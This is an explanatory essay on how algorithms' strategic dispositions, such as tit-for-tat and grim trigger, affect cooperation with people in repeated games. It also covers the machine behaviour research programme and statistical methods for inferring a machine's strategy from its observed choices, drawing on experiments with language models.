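# How the strategies of algorithms shape cooperation with people

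## Strategies, dispositions and capabilities

Algorithms now bargain with customers, set prices, drive among human drivers and talk with people whose interests only partly match theirs. An algorithm's "interest" here is the goal its owner or designer has set, such as a low purchase price, a short journey or a high score in a game. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists study these encounters, often using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The outcome depends partly on how good the algorithm is at its task, but also on its strategy, which includes whether it cooperates first, retaliates when the other side cheats, forgives, or keeps its promises.

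Suppose a firm wants a program to handle its monthly orders from a small supplier. Two programs on sale are equally good at forecasting demand, reading contracts and spotting short deliveries. The strict program pays promptly until the first short delivery and late every month after that. The lenient program pays promptly whatever arrives. A supplier who cares only about profit, and who knows how both programs work, will fill the strict program's orders in full and send the lenient program half-empty crates. The difference comes from how the programs respond to short deliveries, not from how well they detect them.

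### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, based on everything both sides have done so far. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) defines this formally for a game with two actions, cooperate and defect. A strategy maps the history of the first n − 1 rounds to a number p between 0 and 1, and the player cooperates in round n with probability p. The rule has to cover every possible history, even those that never occur, because a threat to retaliate can deter the other side from defecting even if it is never tested.

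Capability is what a system can achieve when that is the goal. A strategic disposition is a system's stable tendency to choose in a certain way when its interests and another party's partly conflict. A disposition is a coarser description than a strategy, since many different strategies share the disposition to cooperate first and retaliate later. The term describes behaviour and implies no motive, so even a ten-line program that answers every defection with a defection has a disposition to retaliate.

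Researchers who test AI systems make nearly the same distinction, using the term "propensity". *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) expresses the distinction mathematically. The usual model of test performance sets the chance of solving a task at σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a is how sharply performance changes from failure to success, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. In that model, more ability never lowers the chance of success. Too much or too little of a tendency can lower it, so the paper's model multiplies two such curves, σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), and rescales the product to peak at 1. Success is then likely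 only when the tendency, now represented by θ, lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. The paper's example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, but a reckless or timid system misses it even if it is good at multiplication.

When Romero and colleagues used instructions to push language models towards one tendency or its opposite, they predicted the models' answers better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone. The four tendencies they tested included risk aversion and a bias for red over blue, but not cooperation, and which tendencies help with prediction varies a great deal from task to task. Their battery of 28 propensities includes cooperativeness, the tendency to prefer joint outcomes, and treats it as separate from competitiveness, the tendency to prefer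 being ahead, since a member of a sports team may be high on both. The instrument is still rough. A second language model, asked to work out which range of a tendency each test question called for, matched the intended range exactly for 30.5% of questions, and for 83.2% it placed both ends of the range within one step of the intended ones.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Most research on strategic dispositions uses small games in which the conflict of interest is easy to see. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives R, the reward. If both defect, each receives P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector receives T, the temptation, and the cooperator receives S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Researchers usually also require 2R > T + S, so that players do better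 by cooperating steadily than by taking turns exploiting each other.

The numbers below come from *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), an experiment in which people played against a language model. Anwar and Georgalos took the numbers from *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty* (Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024), a study of human pairs. Each cell lists the person's points first.

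| | Machine cooperates | Machine defects |
|---|---|---|
| Person cooperates | 30, 30 | 0, 37 |
| Person defects | 37, 0 | 17, 17 |

In a single round, a player always scores more by defecting, getting 37 points instead of 30 against a cooperator and 17 instead of 0 against a defector. If both players reason this way, they get 17 points each, although they would have gotten 30 each by cooperating.

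Repetition can change that, because a player can reward or punish in later rounds what the other did in earlier ones. But if both players know that there will be exactly ten rounds, a player who cares only about earnings defects in the tenth, because no round follows it. Nothing said or done in the ninth round can then affect the tenth, so the player has no reason to cooperate in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Experimenters therefore often leave the ending to chance, with the game going on after each round with a fixed continuation probability, δ. With δ = 0.8, the expected number of rounds is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. Because the probability never changes, a pair starting its eleventh round can still expect to play five rounds, counting that one.

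Under these conditions cooperation can last, but it isn't guaranteed. *Backward Induction for Repeated Games* (2018) explains that the endlessly repeated game has many equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In some of them both players cooperate in every round, but it is also an equilibrium for both to defect in every round.

### The standard strategies

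A handful of rules recur throughout the research. *Always cooperate* and *always defect* ignore what the other player does. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. *Grim trigger* cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects for good. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger are both forms of conditional cooperation, which means cooperating as long as the other player does. They differ only in forgiveness. If a player who has defected returns to cooperation, tit-for-tat cooperates again in the next round, while grim trigger never does. *Win-stay, lose-shift* repeats its last action after a good payoff (T or R) and switches after a bad one.

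All of these fit into one format. A memory-one strategy depends only on the last round, and four numbers describe it, each giving the chance of cooperating after one of the four possible outcomes. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) puts the player's own move first, so CD means "I cooperated and the other player defected". A complete strategy also needs an opening move.

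| Strategy | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Grim trigger never cooperates again after a defection, yet it needs a memory of only one round. It cooperates only if the last round was CC, and once it has defected, that can't happen again unless it cooperates by mistake. The entries can also be fractions. Generous tit-for-tat, for instance, lets some defections pass by having a number above 0 in the CD and DD columns. Suitable fractions also produce the zero-determinant strategies, which force a fixed linear relation between the two players' average payoffs.

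### One person and three machines

A person who wants only to earn as many points as possible faces three machines with δ = 0.8 and knows each machine's rule.

If the machine always cooperates, defection goes unpunished. The person can earn 37 points in each of five expected rounds by defecting, for a total of 185, whereas cooperating would earn 30 per round, for a total of 150. The person therefore defects in every round, and the machine earns 0 points.

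Against grim trigger, cooperating also brings 150 points. Defecting brings 37 points once, and then 17 per round because both sides defect for the rest of the game. The expected number of rounds after the first is four, so the total is 37 + 4 × 17 = 105. The person therefore cooperates, and both sides finish with 150. Defecting later does not help either, because δ is constant and the comparison is the same in every round.

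Against grim trigger, cooperating in every round is worth 30/(1 − δ), and defecting from the first round is worth 37 + 17δ/(1 − δ). The two are equal at δ = (T − R)/(T − P) = 7/20 = 0.35. Below that value, the game is likely to end too soon for the punishment to deter defection, so a self-interested person defects even against this strategy.

Against always defect, cooperating earns nothing and defecting earns 5 × 17 = 85. Both sides get 85.

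| Machine's rule | Person cooperates throughout | Person defects throughout | Machine's score if the person takes the better course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 150 | 185 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 150 | 105 | 150 |
| Always defect | 0 | 85 | 85 |

The person, the payoffs and the length of the game are the same in all three rows, and any programmer could write each machine in a few lines. Only the machine's rule differs, and it moves the person from exploitation to cooperation to mutual defection. Tit-for-tat would work as well as grim trigger here, because steady cooperation against it earns the person 150, compared with 105 for defecting throughout and about 103 for alternating between defection and cooperation.

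Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect a tendency to cause trouble when it is either too weak or too strong, and the machine's own score also fits this pattern. The machine scores lowest when it always cooperates, lower even than when it always defects. Which rule is best depends on whose points are counted. The person scores highest when the machine always cooperates, while the machine scores highest when it plays grim trigger. Their combined score is 300 points with grim trigger, 185 with always cooperate and 170 with always defect.

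### Where real people depart from the example

In practice, people rarely know the machine's rule, as the person in the example does. A common simplification, used in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), is to consider only two possible rules, grim trigger and always defect. Suppose the person thinks the machine plays grim trigger with probability q, and considers cooperating until it defects. Against grim trigger, this plan scores 45 points more than constant defection (150 against 105). Against always defect, it scores 17 points less because of the first round. The plan therefore has the higher expected score when 45q exceeds 17(1 − q), or when q is above about 27%. The case for cooperating is weaker if the machine might also be playing always cooperate, since each round of cooperation with that machine gives up 7 points.

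Anwar and Georgalos's experiment shows how much this uncertainty can matter. In it, 54 people played seven repeated games with these payoffs against GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, with no chance to communicate. The model opened with cooperation in almost every game, and its choices best fitted tit-for-tat. A participant who knew this and wanted to maximise earnings would have cooperated throughout. The participants knew that they faced a language model, but not how it would play. They cooperated in only 49% of rounds, and about 40% of them seemed to be playing always defect. The share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three. People may have been slowly working out the model's strategy, but growing familiarity with the game could produce the same rise.

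However, people who know an algorithm's strategy do not necessarily respond to it in the best way. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, told participants that a computer would play grim trigger, quizzed them on what that meant, and showed them the computer's next move before each decision. With the study's payoffs (T = 120, R = 75, P = 30, S = 15), the best strategy was to cooperate in every round if δ was above 0.5 and defect in every round if it was below. Across two groups of students and one of online workers, between 1% and 3% of people did this in all their games. Between 40% and 54% cooperated at least once after triggering the computer's permanent punishment, a choice that loses points whatever δ is. Others cooperated for a while and then defected in the round they guessed would be the last, although a constant δ gives no basis for such a guess.

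These people did respond to the incentives. In the first student group, first-round cooperation rose from about 10% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7, so the worked example gets the direction of people's responses right but overstates their precision. Errors also clustered where, in theory, they reduced earnings only slightly. At δ = 0.4, just below the threshold, more than half of the people in that group and of the online workers cooperated when defecting would have paid slightly more. Duffy and colleagues attribute this to inattention. In their account, people who have not fully worked out the game fall back on what usually works outside the laboratory, which is often cooperation.

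Fairness and kindness also affect whether people cooperate. In the example, a person who defects against always cooperate gains 7 points a round, and the machine loses 30. Someone who values a point for the machine's owner at a quarter of a point of their own would rather cooperate, because 30 + 7.5 is more than 37. Always cooperate would then do as well as grim trigger. Duffy and colleagues chose a computer opponent partly to exclude such motives, so their results cannot show how strong the motives are when a person gains or loses by the machine's results.

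Machines and people also defect by mistake. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a set of test scenarios for learning agents, includes a partner that plays tit-for-tat but occasionally defects when it should cooperate. A strict tit-for-tat player responds to the mistake by defecting, the partner retaliates, and the two continue to defect in turn, even though neither has become less disposed to cooperate. Making the rule a little more generous, so that a player sometimes cooperates after a defection, ends this cycle but allows some exploitation by players who defect on purpose.

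### Cooperation at somebody else's expense

The payoff table counts only the two players' points, so it leaves out any effect on other people. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda for building systems that cooperate well, lists cases in which cooperation harms others. Criminals cooperate through darknet markets with reputation systems, interest groups work together to transfer wealth to themselves without producing any, students share answers in an examination, and sellers collude on prices. For two sellers, "cooperate" means keeping the price high and "defect" means cutting it. Grim trigger protected both players from exploitation in the example, but here a seller can use it to punish the other for offering customers a better deal.

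## The research programme on machine behaviour

A shopper dealing with a pricing program or a driver next to a driverless car sees only what the machine does, and the same is true of most researchers. In *Machine behaviour*, published in Nature, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) proposed a field of science to study machines from this position. The 23 researchers came from computer science, economics, biology and several other disciplines. They asked scientists to treat algorithms as a class of actors with their own patterns of behaviour, and to study them by observation and experiment, as biologists study animals.

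In a 2019 interview with Quanta Magazine, *The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence*, first author Iyad Rahwan said the idea began two years earlier, when he wondered why his friend Iain Couzin, who studies animal behaviour, was not studying online bots, and why only computer scientists studied AI algorithms. The paper is modelled on *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), in which the Nobel laureate Herbert Simon asked whether there could be a science of artificial objects as there is of natural ones.

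Engineers already test their machines, but mostly against a target, such as accuracy in recognising objects or the number of games won. Rahwan imagines a world in which driverless cars have eliminated 90% of fatal accidents, but one maker's cars kill far fewer passengers than other makers' cars and twice as many pedestrians. Those cars could pass every performance test, because the tests measure capability and not the strategic disposition reflected in the split between passenger and pedestrian deaths.

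Rahwan considers a machine worth studying in this way if its behaviour cannot be derived completely from its design. A machine can meet this criterion without being sophisticated. For example, a bot that only reposts other people's messages can qualify, because the effects depend on how people and other bots react. A washing machine does not qualify, since engineers can predict nearly everything it does, including its faults.

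### Four questions about one algorithm

The paper's questions come from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of ethology, the study of animal behaviour. He asked about a behaviour's mechanism, development, function and evolution. The first two concern how an animal comes to behave as it does, and the last two concern why. The strict ordering program from the earlier example, which pays a supplier late every month after the first short delivery, can serve as a test case for all four.

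The mechanism is whatever triggers and produces the behaviour at the time. In the strict program, this includes the line of code that checks for a past short delivery and the scanner that counts the crates. If the scanner misses a crate, the program starts punishing a supplier who delivered in full. Rahwan and colleagues make the same point about driverless cars: how they overtake depends on the accuracy of their sensors and steering as well as on the driving algorithm.

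Development is how a particular machine acquired a behaviour, such as paying a supplier late after a short delivery. A programmer may have written the rule, or the program may have learned it from records of human buyers who did the same. The program may also have tried paying late and found that later deliveries were fuller. Learning algorithms such as S++ and S#, which choose among ready-made strategies as a game goes on, learn in this last way. Knowing how a machine acquired a behaviour helps predict whether it will last, because a written rule stays until somebody edits it, while a program that is still learning may stop retaliating once it no longer works.

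A behaviour's function is what it does now for the people who keep the machine in use. In the earlier example with three machines, the strict program's rule, grim trigger, earned far more points than always cooperating. A firm that sees such a difference will keep the strict program, and its rivals will want one too. The paper describes this process in finance, where successful trading strategies spread as developers change employers or competitors work out what a rival's program is doing. But the benefit depends on the surroundings. If bad harvests cause most of the short deliveries, paying suppliers late drives them away without increasing what they deliver.

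Evolution is the behaviour's history across earlier machines. Suppose the seller of the strict program adapted it from one for building sites, where a single missed delivery can stop all work. Permanent punishment may have made sense there, and it was carried over with the reused code. The program's present use alone would not explain its harshness. Software also spreads in ways that animal traits can't. One update can give millions of cars a new behaviour at once, and a patent can stop a useful behaviour from spreading.

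Rahwan and colleagues accept that the biological comparison is weakest on this last question, because animals have no designer with a goal. They also warn against reading human or animal traits into machines, and point out that researchers can take a machine apart and modify it far more easily than an animal. The four questions still apply despite these differences, because they only list what an explanation should cover. By 2019, computer scientists had made most of their progress on mechanism and development, and had paid less attention to function and evolution.

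### From one machine to mixed groups

Researchers can ask each question at three scales. At the smallest scale, they study individual machines, either by observing one machine under different conditions or by comparing several machines under the same condition. A researcher could send the strict program short deliveries of different sizes to see which sizes trigger a reaction, or send identical deliveries to five competing programs and compare their payments.

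The next scale is a group of machines. Two strict programs that trade with each other may cooperate for years until one scanner error makes them punish each other permanently. In financial markets, algorithms respond to each other faster than any human trader can. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on groups of people and machines, reports that high-speed trading algorithms usually steady prices over short periods. They worsened the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden collapse in share prices, but did not cause it. Such algorithms react to the same public information in similar ways, so their trades tend to move together.

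Mixed groups of people and machines are the largest scale and, according to Rahwan and colleagues, among the hardest to study, because the people and machines influence each other. For example, suppliers who learn the strict program's rule will send full crates. If the firm then trains its next program on those deliveries, the data will include few short crates, and the new program may never learn how to respond to them.

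Wikipedia's bots fix links, tag articles and undo vandalism, and pairs of them sometimes reverse each other's edits over long periods. According to Tsvetkova and colleagues, these exchanges are mostly routine maintenance or reflect disagreements between the bots' human owners, though Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, still cite them as an example of persistent conflict. A record of two programs' actions can look like retaliation even when neither responds to the other. To tell the difference, a researcher has to change one program's behaviour and see whether the other's changes, or look at how the programs work. The second option is available for Wikipedia's bots because they are open source and documented.

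### Why reading the code is not enough

Even a complete description of a strategy does not say what will happen until the partner is known too. Tit-for-tat takes one line to write. With the payoffs from the earlier example, it produces three quite different records:

| Partner of a tit-for-tat player | How often tit-for-tat cooperates | Its points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Every round | 30 |
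| Always defect | First round only | 0, then 17 |
| Tit-for-tat, after one accidental defection | Every second round | 37 and 0 in turn, 18.5 on average |

Here anyone can work out the results with pencil and paper. When a system learns from data, the training code may be short, but the system's behaviour depends on what it learned, and even its designers may struggle to explain a particular output. Rahwan and colleagues add that a machine can change its own surroundings, which makes its behaviour even harder to predict. For instance, a pricing program may lead rivals to change their prices, and then has to respond to a market that was not in its training data.

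The partners in an algorithm's training data also matter. Tsvetkova and colleagues cite research in which bargaining algorithms trained on markets of human traders adapted poorly to negotiations between people and machines. Driverless cars that have learned from human driving can likewise cause traffic jams when they fail to interact properly with each other. In both cases, testing the algorithms with the kind of partner they had learned from would have given misleadingly good results.

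The code can still rule out explanations, as in the Wikipedia case, and suggest which experiments to run.

### Obstacles to studying machines in use

Companies keep much of their important code and data secret, so outsiders often see only a system's inputs and outputs. Rahwan and colleagues list further obstacles. Studying a platform may require fake profiles or a disguised identity, which its terms of service forbid. A company may sue researchers if their findings damage its reputation. In 2019 it was also unclear whether breaking terms of service could bring civil or criminal penalties under laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the uncertainty alone could discourage research.

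Experiments on live systems can also harm ordinary users. For example, flooding a marketplace with test orders may change the prices customers pay. Tsvetkova and colleagues suggest using hidden bots only where such bots already operate, and only for ordinary, harmless actions, though they expect some users to object even then. The remaining obstacle is institutional, because the people who build AI systems seldom have training in behavioural experiments, and behavioural scientists often can't judge the quality of an AI system. Rahwan and colleagues wanted universities and public funders to support large, neutral studies that bring the two groups together.

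Secrecy remains an obstacle in 2026, but it affects some studies more than others. OpenAI doesn't publish the internal parameters of GPT-5.2, the language model in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, but it sells access to the model, which was enough for them to study its strategy. A retailer's pricing program is much harder to study because outsiders usually can't see, let alone control, the stock levels and sales figures it responds to.

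Rahwan and colleagues note that designers can change a machine's behaviour after its release. If a company updates the software without announcing it, a researcher who repeats an experiment and gets a different result cannot tell whether the machine has changed or the first result was a fluke. Recording the model's version helps only if the company reports versions accurately and keeps the old ones available.

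Terms of service are likely to remain an obstacle wherever companies write their own and the law gives researchers no right of access. Yasseri and colleagues find that much of the research still concerns one person with one machine, and call for long field studies and more use of the records people leave online. Poor access probably explains part of this gap, and convenience may explain some of it too. Another reason is that controlled experiments can separate cause from coincidence.

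### Who is responsible for the machine

Some researchers object to calling machines actors. In his interview with Quanta Magazine, Rahwan named Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist then at the University of Bath, as a critic. He said she believes that giving agency to machines takes agency and responsibility away from people who may be misbehaving. The programme's own publicity invited this criticism. Houser (2019), in *To prevent the apocalypse MIT says to study machine behavior*, quotes Rahwan as announcing "the rise of machines with agency".

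The Nature paper states that studying a machine's behaviour does not imply that the machine has independent agency or carries moral responsibility. When a dog bites someone, the owner is responsible, but it is still useful to know what makes dogs bite. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) makes a similar point about human agents. An employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, so calling someone an agent does not excuse the person or company they act for.

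These replies show that a researcher can call a machine an actor without excusing anybody, but companies and courts may not be as careful. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal analysis, warns that if liability depended mainly on who was to blame, designers and operators might cite a system's autonomy to escape it. Wikipedia offers some evidence that people can keep a machine's owner in mind. Editors who clash with its policing bots mostly criticise the rules that the bots enforce, and Tsvetkova and colleagues think this suggests that editors see the bots as extensions of their owners. But Wikipedia registers and labels its bots, and few businesses do the same for their algorithms.

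The comparison with a dog also assumes a known owner. If the strict program wrongly pays a supplier late, the blame could fall on the firm that uses it, the company that wrote it or the maker of the scanner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the harder case of an autonomous system with no human operator. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) adds that when AI agents trigger each other's actions, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers, but leaves open who should bear it. So the reply works well for one machine with a known owner, but less well for the groups of machines that the programme is also meant to study.

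*Beyond Personhood* (2024) rejects the framing entirely and proposes treating an AI system as the outcome of a political process. On that view, the main questions about the strict program are who chose permanent punishment and whether suppliers had any say. Those are good questions, but a supplier deciding how many crates to send next month also needs to know what the program will do. Researchers can pursue both kinds of inquiry, and both include the developmental question of who gave the machine its behaviour.

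### The sociology of humans and machines

Tsvetkova and colleagues present their work as extending the machine behaviour programme. They call for a "new sociology of humans and machines", which would study people and machines as members of a single social system and look for outcomes that neither group's behaviour explains alone. They distinguish three ways that adding machines changes such a system. All three could occur in a market where some firms replace their purchasing clerks with the strict program.

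First-order effects arise because machines behave differently from people. Clerks sometimes forgive, so when an unforgiving program replaces them, more disputes end in permanent late payment, even if no supplier notices the change. Second-order effects come from new kinds of interaction, as suppliers treat a program differently from a clerk and programs begin to deal with other programs. Third-order effects change how people treat one another. A supplier who suspects that any buyer may be a program might become less generous towards the remaining clerks. An experiment with one person and one machine can detect first-order effects and some second-order effects, but it cannot show how people go on to treat one another.

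Larger systems can also have strengths that no single machine has. When ClueBot NG, a bot that removes vandalism from Wikipedia, went offline, other bots and human editors still removed the vandalism, but more slowly. Tsvetkova and colleagues credit the variety of tools and people involved and advise regulators to protect such variety.

Yasseri and colleagues extend the approach by separating three things: what a machine does, what people take it to be doing, and the rules of the organisation around it. In their example, an AI system recommends how to divide up work. In one office, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides. In another, they take effect unless an employee justifies an exception. The system is equally capable in both offices but has far more influence in the second, and responsibility stays with the people who set up the arrangement.

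People may also fail to recognise an algorithm's retaliation, even when it answers every defection with a defection. Suppose a strict program pays a supplier late whenever the supplier sends half-empty crates. If the supplier mistakes the late payments for a software fault, they will complain to the help desk and keep sending half-empty crates.

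## How a strategy is inferred from observed choices

When researchers can't read a machine's rule, they must infer it from a record of what both sides did in each round. They may infer the wrong rule.

### Why a cooperation rate is not enough

The shortest summary of such a record is the share of rounds in which the machine cooperated, but different strategies can produce the same share. A machine that cooperated in 50 rounds out of 100 may have chosen at random with equal odds each time, or played tit-for-tat against someone who defected about half the time. It may also have played grim trigger against an opponent who first defected in round 50, or win-stay, lose-shift against an opponent who always defected, because that rule then switches after every round.

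The best response depends on which machine a person faces. With the payoffs from the earlier example, a person facing the coin-tosser earns an average of 27 points a round by defecting and 15 by cooperating. Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation earns more points than defecting.

A player's cooperation rate also depends on its opponents. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 language models on 38 games. Sixteen models played against each other and against simple programs, while nine of the more capable ones played only against the programs. When a model from one group cooperates more than a model from the other, the difference may come partly from their opponents.

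### Counting responses to each situation

A researcher can learn more from a record by sorting the rounds by what happened just before them. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, note that memory-one strategies approximate human play in experiments reasonably well. A researcher can estimate such a strategy just by counting. To estimate the machine's chance of cooperating after CD, for example, the researcher divides the number of times it cooperated right after a CD round by the number of CD rounds, excluding any that ended a game.

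Take this short game:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | C | D | C | C | D |
| Machine | C | C | D | C | C |

The machine cooperated both times after CC, defected the one time after CD, and cooperated the one time after DC. Its estimated probabilities of cooperating are therefore 1, 0 and 1, with no estimate for DD, which never occurred. These estimates are consistent with tit-for-tat, but those for CD and DC each rest on a single round.

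The usual formula for the standard error of such an estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the estimated chance and n is how often the situation arose. If a machine cooperated in 5 of 20 rounds after CD, the estimate is 25%, give or take about 10 percentage points. Halving that error takes four times as many CD rounds. The formula is misleading when the estimate is 0 or 1, because it gives an error of zero. If a machine never cooperated in 20 such rounds, its true chance of cooperating after CD could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

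Affonso uses a coarser version that sorts rounds only by the opponent's last move. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after the opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after the opponent defected. Affonso calls it a strict reciprocator, close to tit-for-tat. For Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 83.6% and 0.3%, and Affonso calls it a grudge-holder, close to grim trigger. But tit-for-tat and grim trigger both defect right after a defection, so a low forgiveness rate (the rate of cooperation after a defection) doesn't distinguish them. They differ after DC, when the machine has defected in punishment and the opponent has returned to cooperating, and Affonso's method merges those rounds with the CC rounds. Affonso also applies the labels unevenly. GPT-4.1 is labeled a reciprocator with a forgiveness rate of 1.5%, while Gemini 3 Pro is labeled a grudge-holder with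 a higher rate of 2.8%.

The same merging may explain why LLaMA 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, cooperated more often after its opponent defected (22.2%) than after its opponent cooperated (14.3%). Affonso describes this pattern as matching no known rule of thumb. Win-stay, lose-shift can produce it in a machine that has started to defect, because the machine keeps defecting against an opponent who cooperates and tries cooperation again after mutual defection. Sorting the choices by the machine's own last move as well would show whether this happened.

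### Scripted opponents

The situations that distinguish one strategy from another may rarely arise in ordinary play. A researcher can create them with a scripted opponent, a program that cooperates and defects at moments chosen in advance. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) found in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* that GPT-4 always defected after another agent had defected only once. A tit-for-tat player would have cooperated again once the other agent did.

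The table shows how players who make no errors would respond to two scripts. It includes T2, the rule of defecting for two rounds after a defection and then cooperating again.

| Machine's rule | Opponent plays C D C C C | Opponent plays C D D C C |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C C C C C | C C C C C |
| Tit-for-tat | C C D C C | C C D D C |
| Grim trigger | C C D D D | C C D D D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C C D D D | C C D C C |
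| T2 | C C D D C | C C D D C |
| Always defect | D D D D D | D D D D D |

The script with one defection cannot separate grim trigger from win-stay, lose-shift, because both keep defecting after the opponent returns to cooperation. The script with two defections separates them but cannot separate tit-for-tat from T2. Together, the scripts distinguish all six rules if the machine makes no mistakes. Real machines do make mistakes, so researchers have to repeat each script many times.

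Opponents that respond to the machine's choices are less useful for inferring its strategy. Affonso's 13 programs for the prisoner's dilemma include tit-for-tat and grim trigger, neither of which defects first. If the machine also never defects first, both players cooperate to the end, and the researcher can't see how the machine responds to defection. The programs that always defect or choose at random avoid this problem because they can defect even when the machine has always cooperated.

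The wording of the test can also affect a language model's choices. Its training data probably includes a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma, so a prompt that contains the word "defect" may elicit the choice recommended in textbooks. Affonso replaced the names of the two actions with randomly chosen pairs of letters and shuffled their order. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the colours blue and yellow. A model could still recognise the game from its payoffs.

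### Strategy frequency estimation

After counting choices, the researcher still has to judge which rule the counts resemble. Strategy frequency estimation instead starts with a list of candidate rules and calculates how probable the observed choices would be under each. Anwar and Georgalos applied this method to both their human participants and GPT-5.2, using the six rules in the table above as candidates. They trace it to work by the economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette in 2011 and by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber in 2012.

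The method allows for mistakes. In each round a player does what the rule prescribes with probability 1 − γ and the opposite with probability γ, the error rate. If a record has n rounds and m of them match rule k, the likelihood of the record under that rule is

P(record | k) = (1 − γ)^m × γ^(n − m)

Nobody knows in advance which player follows which rule, so the method also gives each rule a population share, π_k, the fraction of players who follow it. The probability of player i's record is then the average of its likelihoods under all the rules, weighted by their shares. A computer looks for the shares and the error rate that make the whole set of records as probable as possible, which means maximising

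Σ_i ln( Σ_k π_k P(record_i | k) )

with no share below zero and all shares adding up to 1. The logarithm turns a product over players into a sum, which is easier to compute.

The five-round game above shows how the likelihoods work. Suppose the error rate is 10% and there are four candidate strategies, all equally probable beforehand.

| Candidate | Prescribed moves | Matches | Likelihood | Probability afterwards |
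|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C C D C C | 5 | 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590 | 89% |
| Always cooperate | C C C C C | 4 | 0.9⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 0.066 | 10% |
| Grim trigger | C C D D D | 3 | 0.9³ × 0.1² ≈ 0.007 | 1% |
| Always defect | D D D D D | 1 | 0.9 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.00009 | 0.01% |

Each figure in the last column is the rule's likelihood divided by the sum of all four likelihoods, which is about 0.663. Nearly all the evidence for telling the rules apart comes from the machine's response to the opponent's defection in round 2. The defection in round 5 provided no evidence, because the game ended before the machine could respond.

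The starting probabilities matter when the record is this short. If 60% of comparable machines always cooperate, 20% play grim trigger, 10% play tit-for-tat and 10% always defect, tit-for-tat is only 59% probable after the same five rounds.

The likelihood also depends on what a strategy prescribes after a mistake. In the table, grim trigger prescribes defection in every round after the opponent defects, so the machine's cooperation in rounds 4 and 5 counts as two errors. The memory-one version in the earlier table of strategies depends only on the last round. Since both players cooperated in round 4, it prescribes cooperation in round 5, and its likelihood rises to 0.066. Two research teams could therefore both list "grim trigger" among their candidates and get different answers from the same data.

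In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) had people write down their strategies so that the method could be checked against known answers. In the main version, each participant wrote a plan that stated what to do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. For 20 minutes participants kept choosing for themselves and could revise the plan between games. After that, all their decisions followed the plan and earned them money, so they had a reason to write down what they really wanted to do. Most of the plans were always defect, tit-for-tat or grim trigger.

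Estimates from the round-by-round choices were fairly close to the written plans, with one large error. In the version with δ = 0.75 and a high reward for mutual cooperation, 36% of people had written down tit-for-tat, but Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated its share at 13%. They overestimated grim trigger (56% instead of 41%) and always cooperate (17% instead of 9%). In another version, with δ = 0.9 and a lower reward, the estimate for tit-for-tat was 50%, the same as its share of the plans. While people were still choosing for themselves, they cooperated in 77% of rounds in the first version and 53% in the second. Frequent cooperation probably caused the error, since it leaves few defections to learn from.

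### When several rules fit equally well

Suppose the opponent and the machine in the example both cooperate in all five rounds. Always cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger now prescribe the same five moves, so each has a likelihood of 0.590. If all three were equally probable beforehand, each ends with a probability of one third. A hundred more such rounds would leave those probabilities unchanged. This identification problem arises because the rules differ only in what they do after a defection, and neither player has defected.

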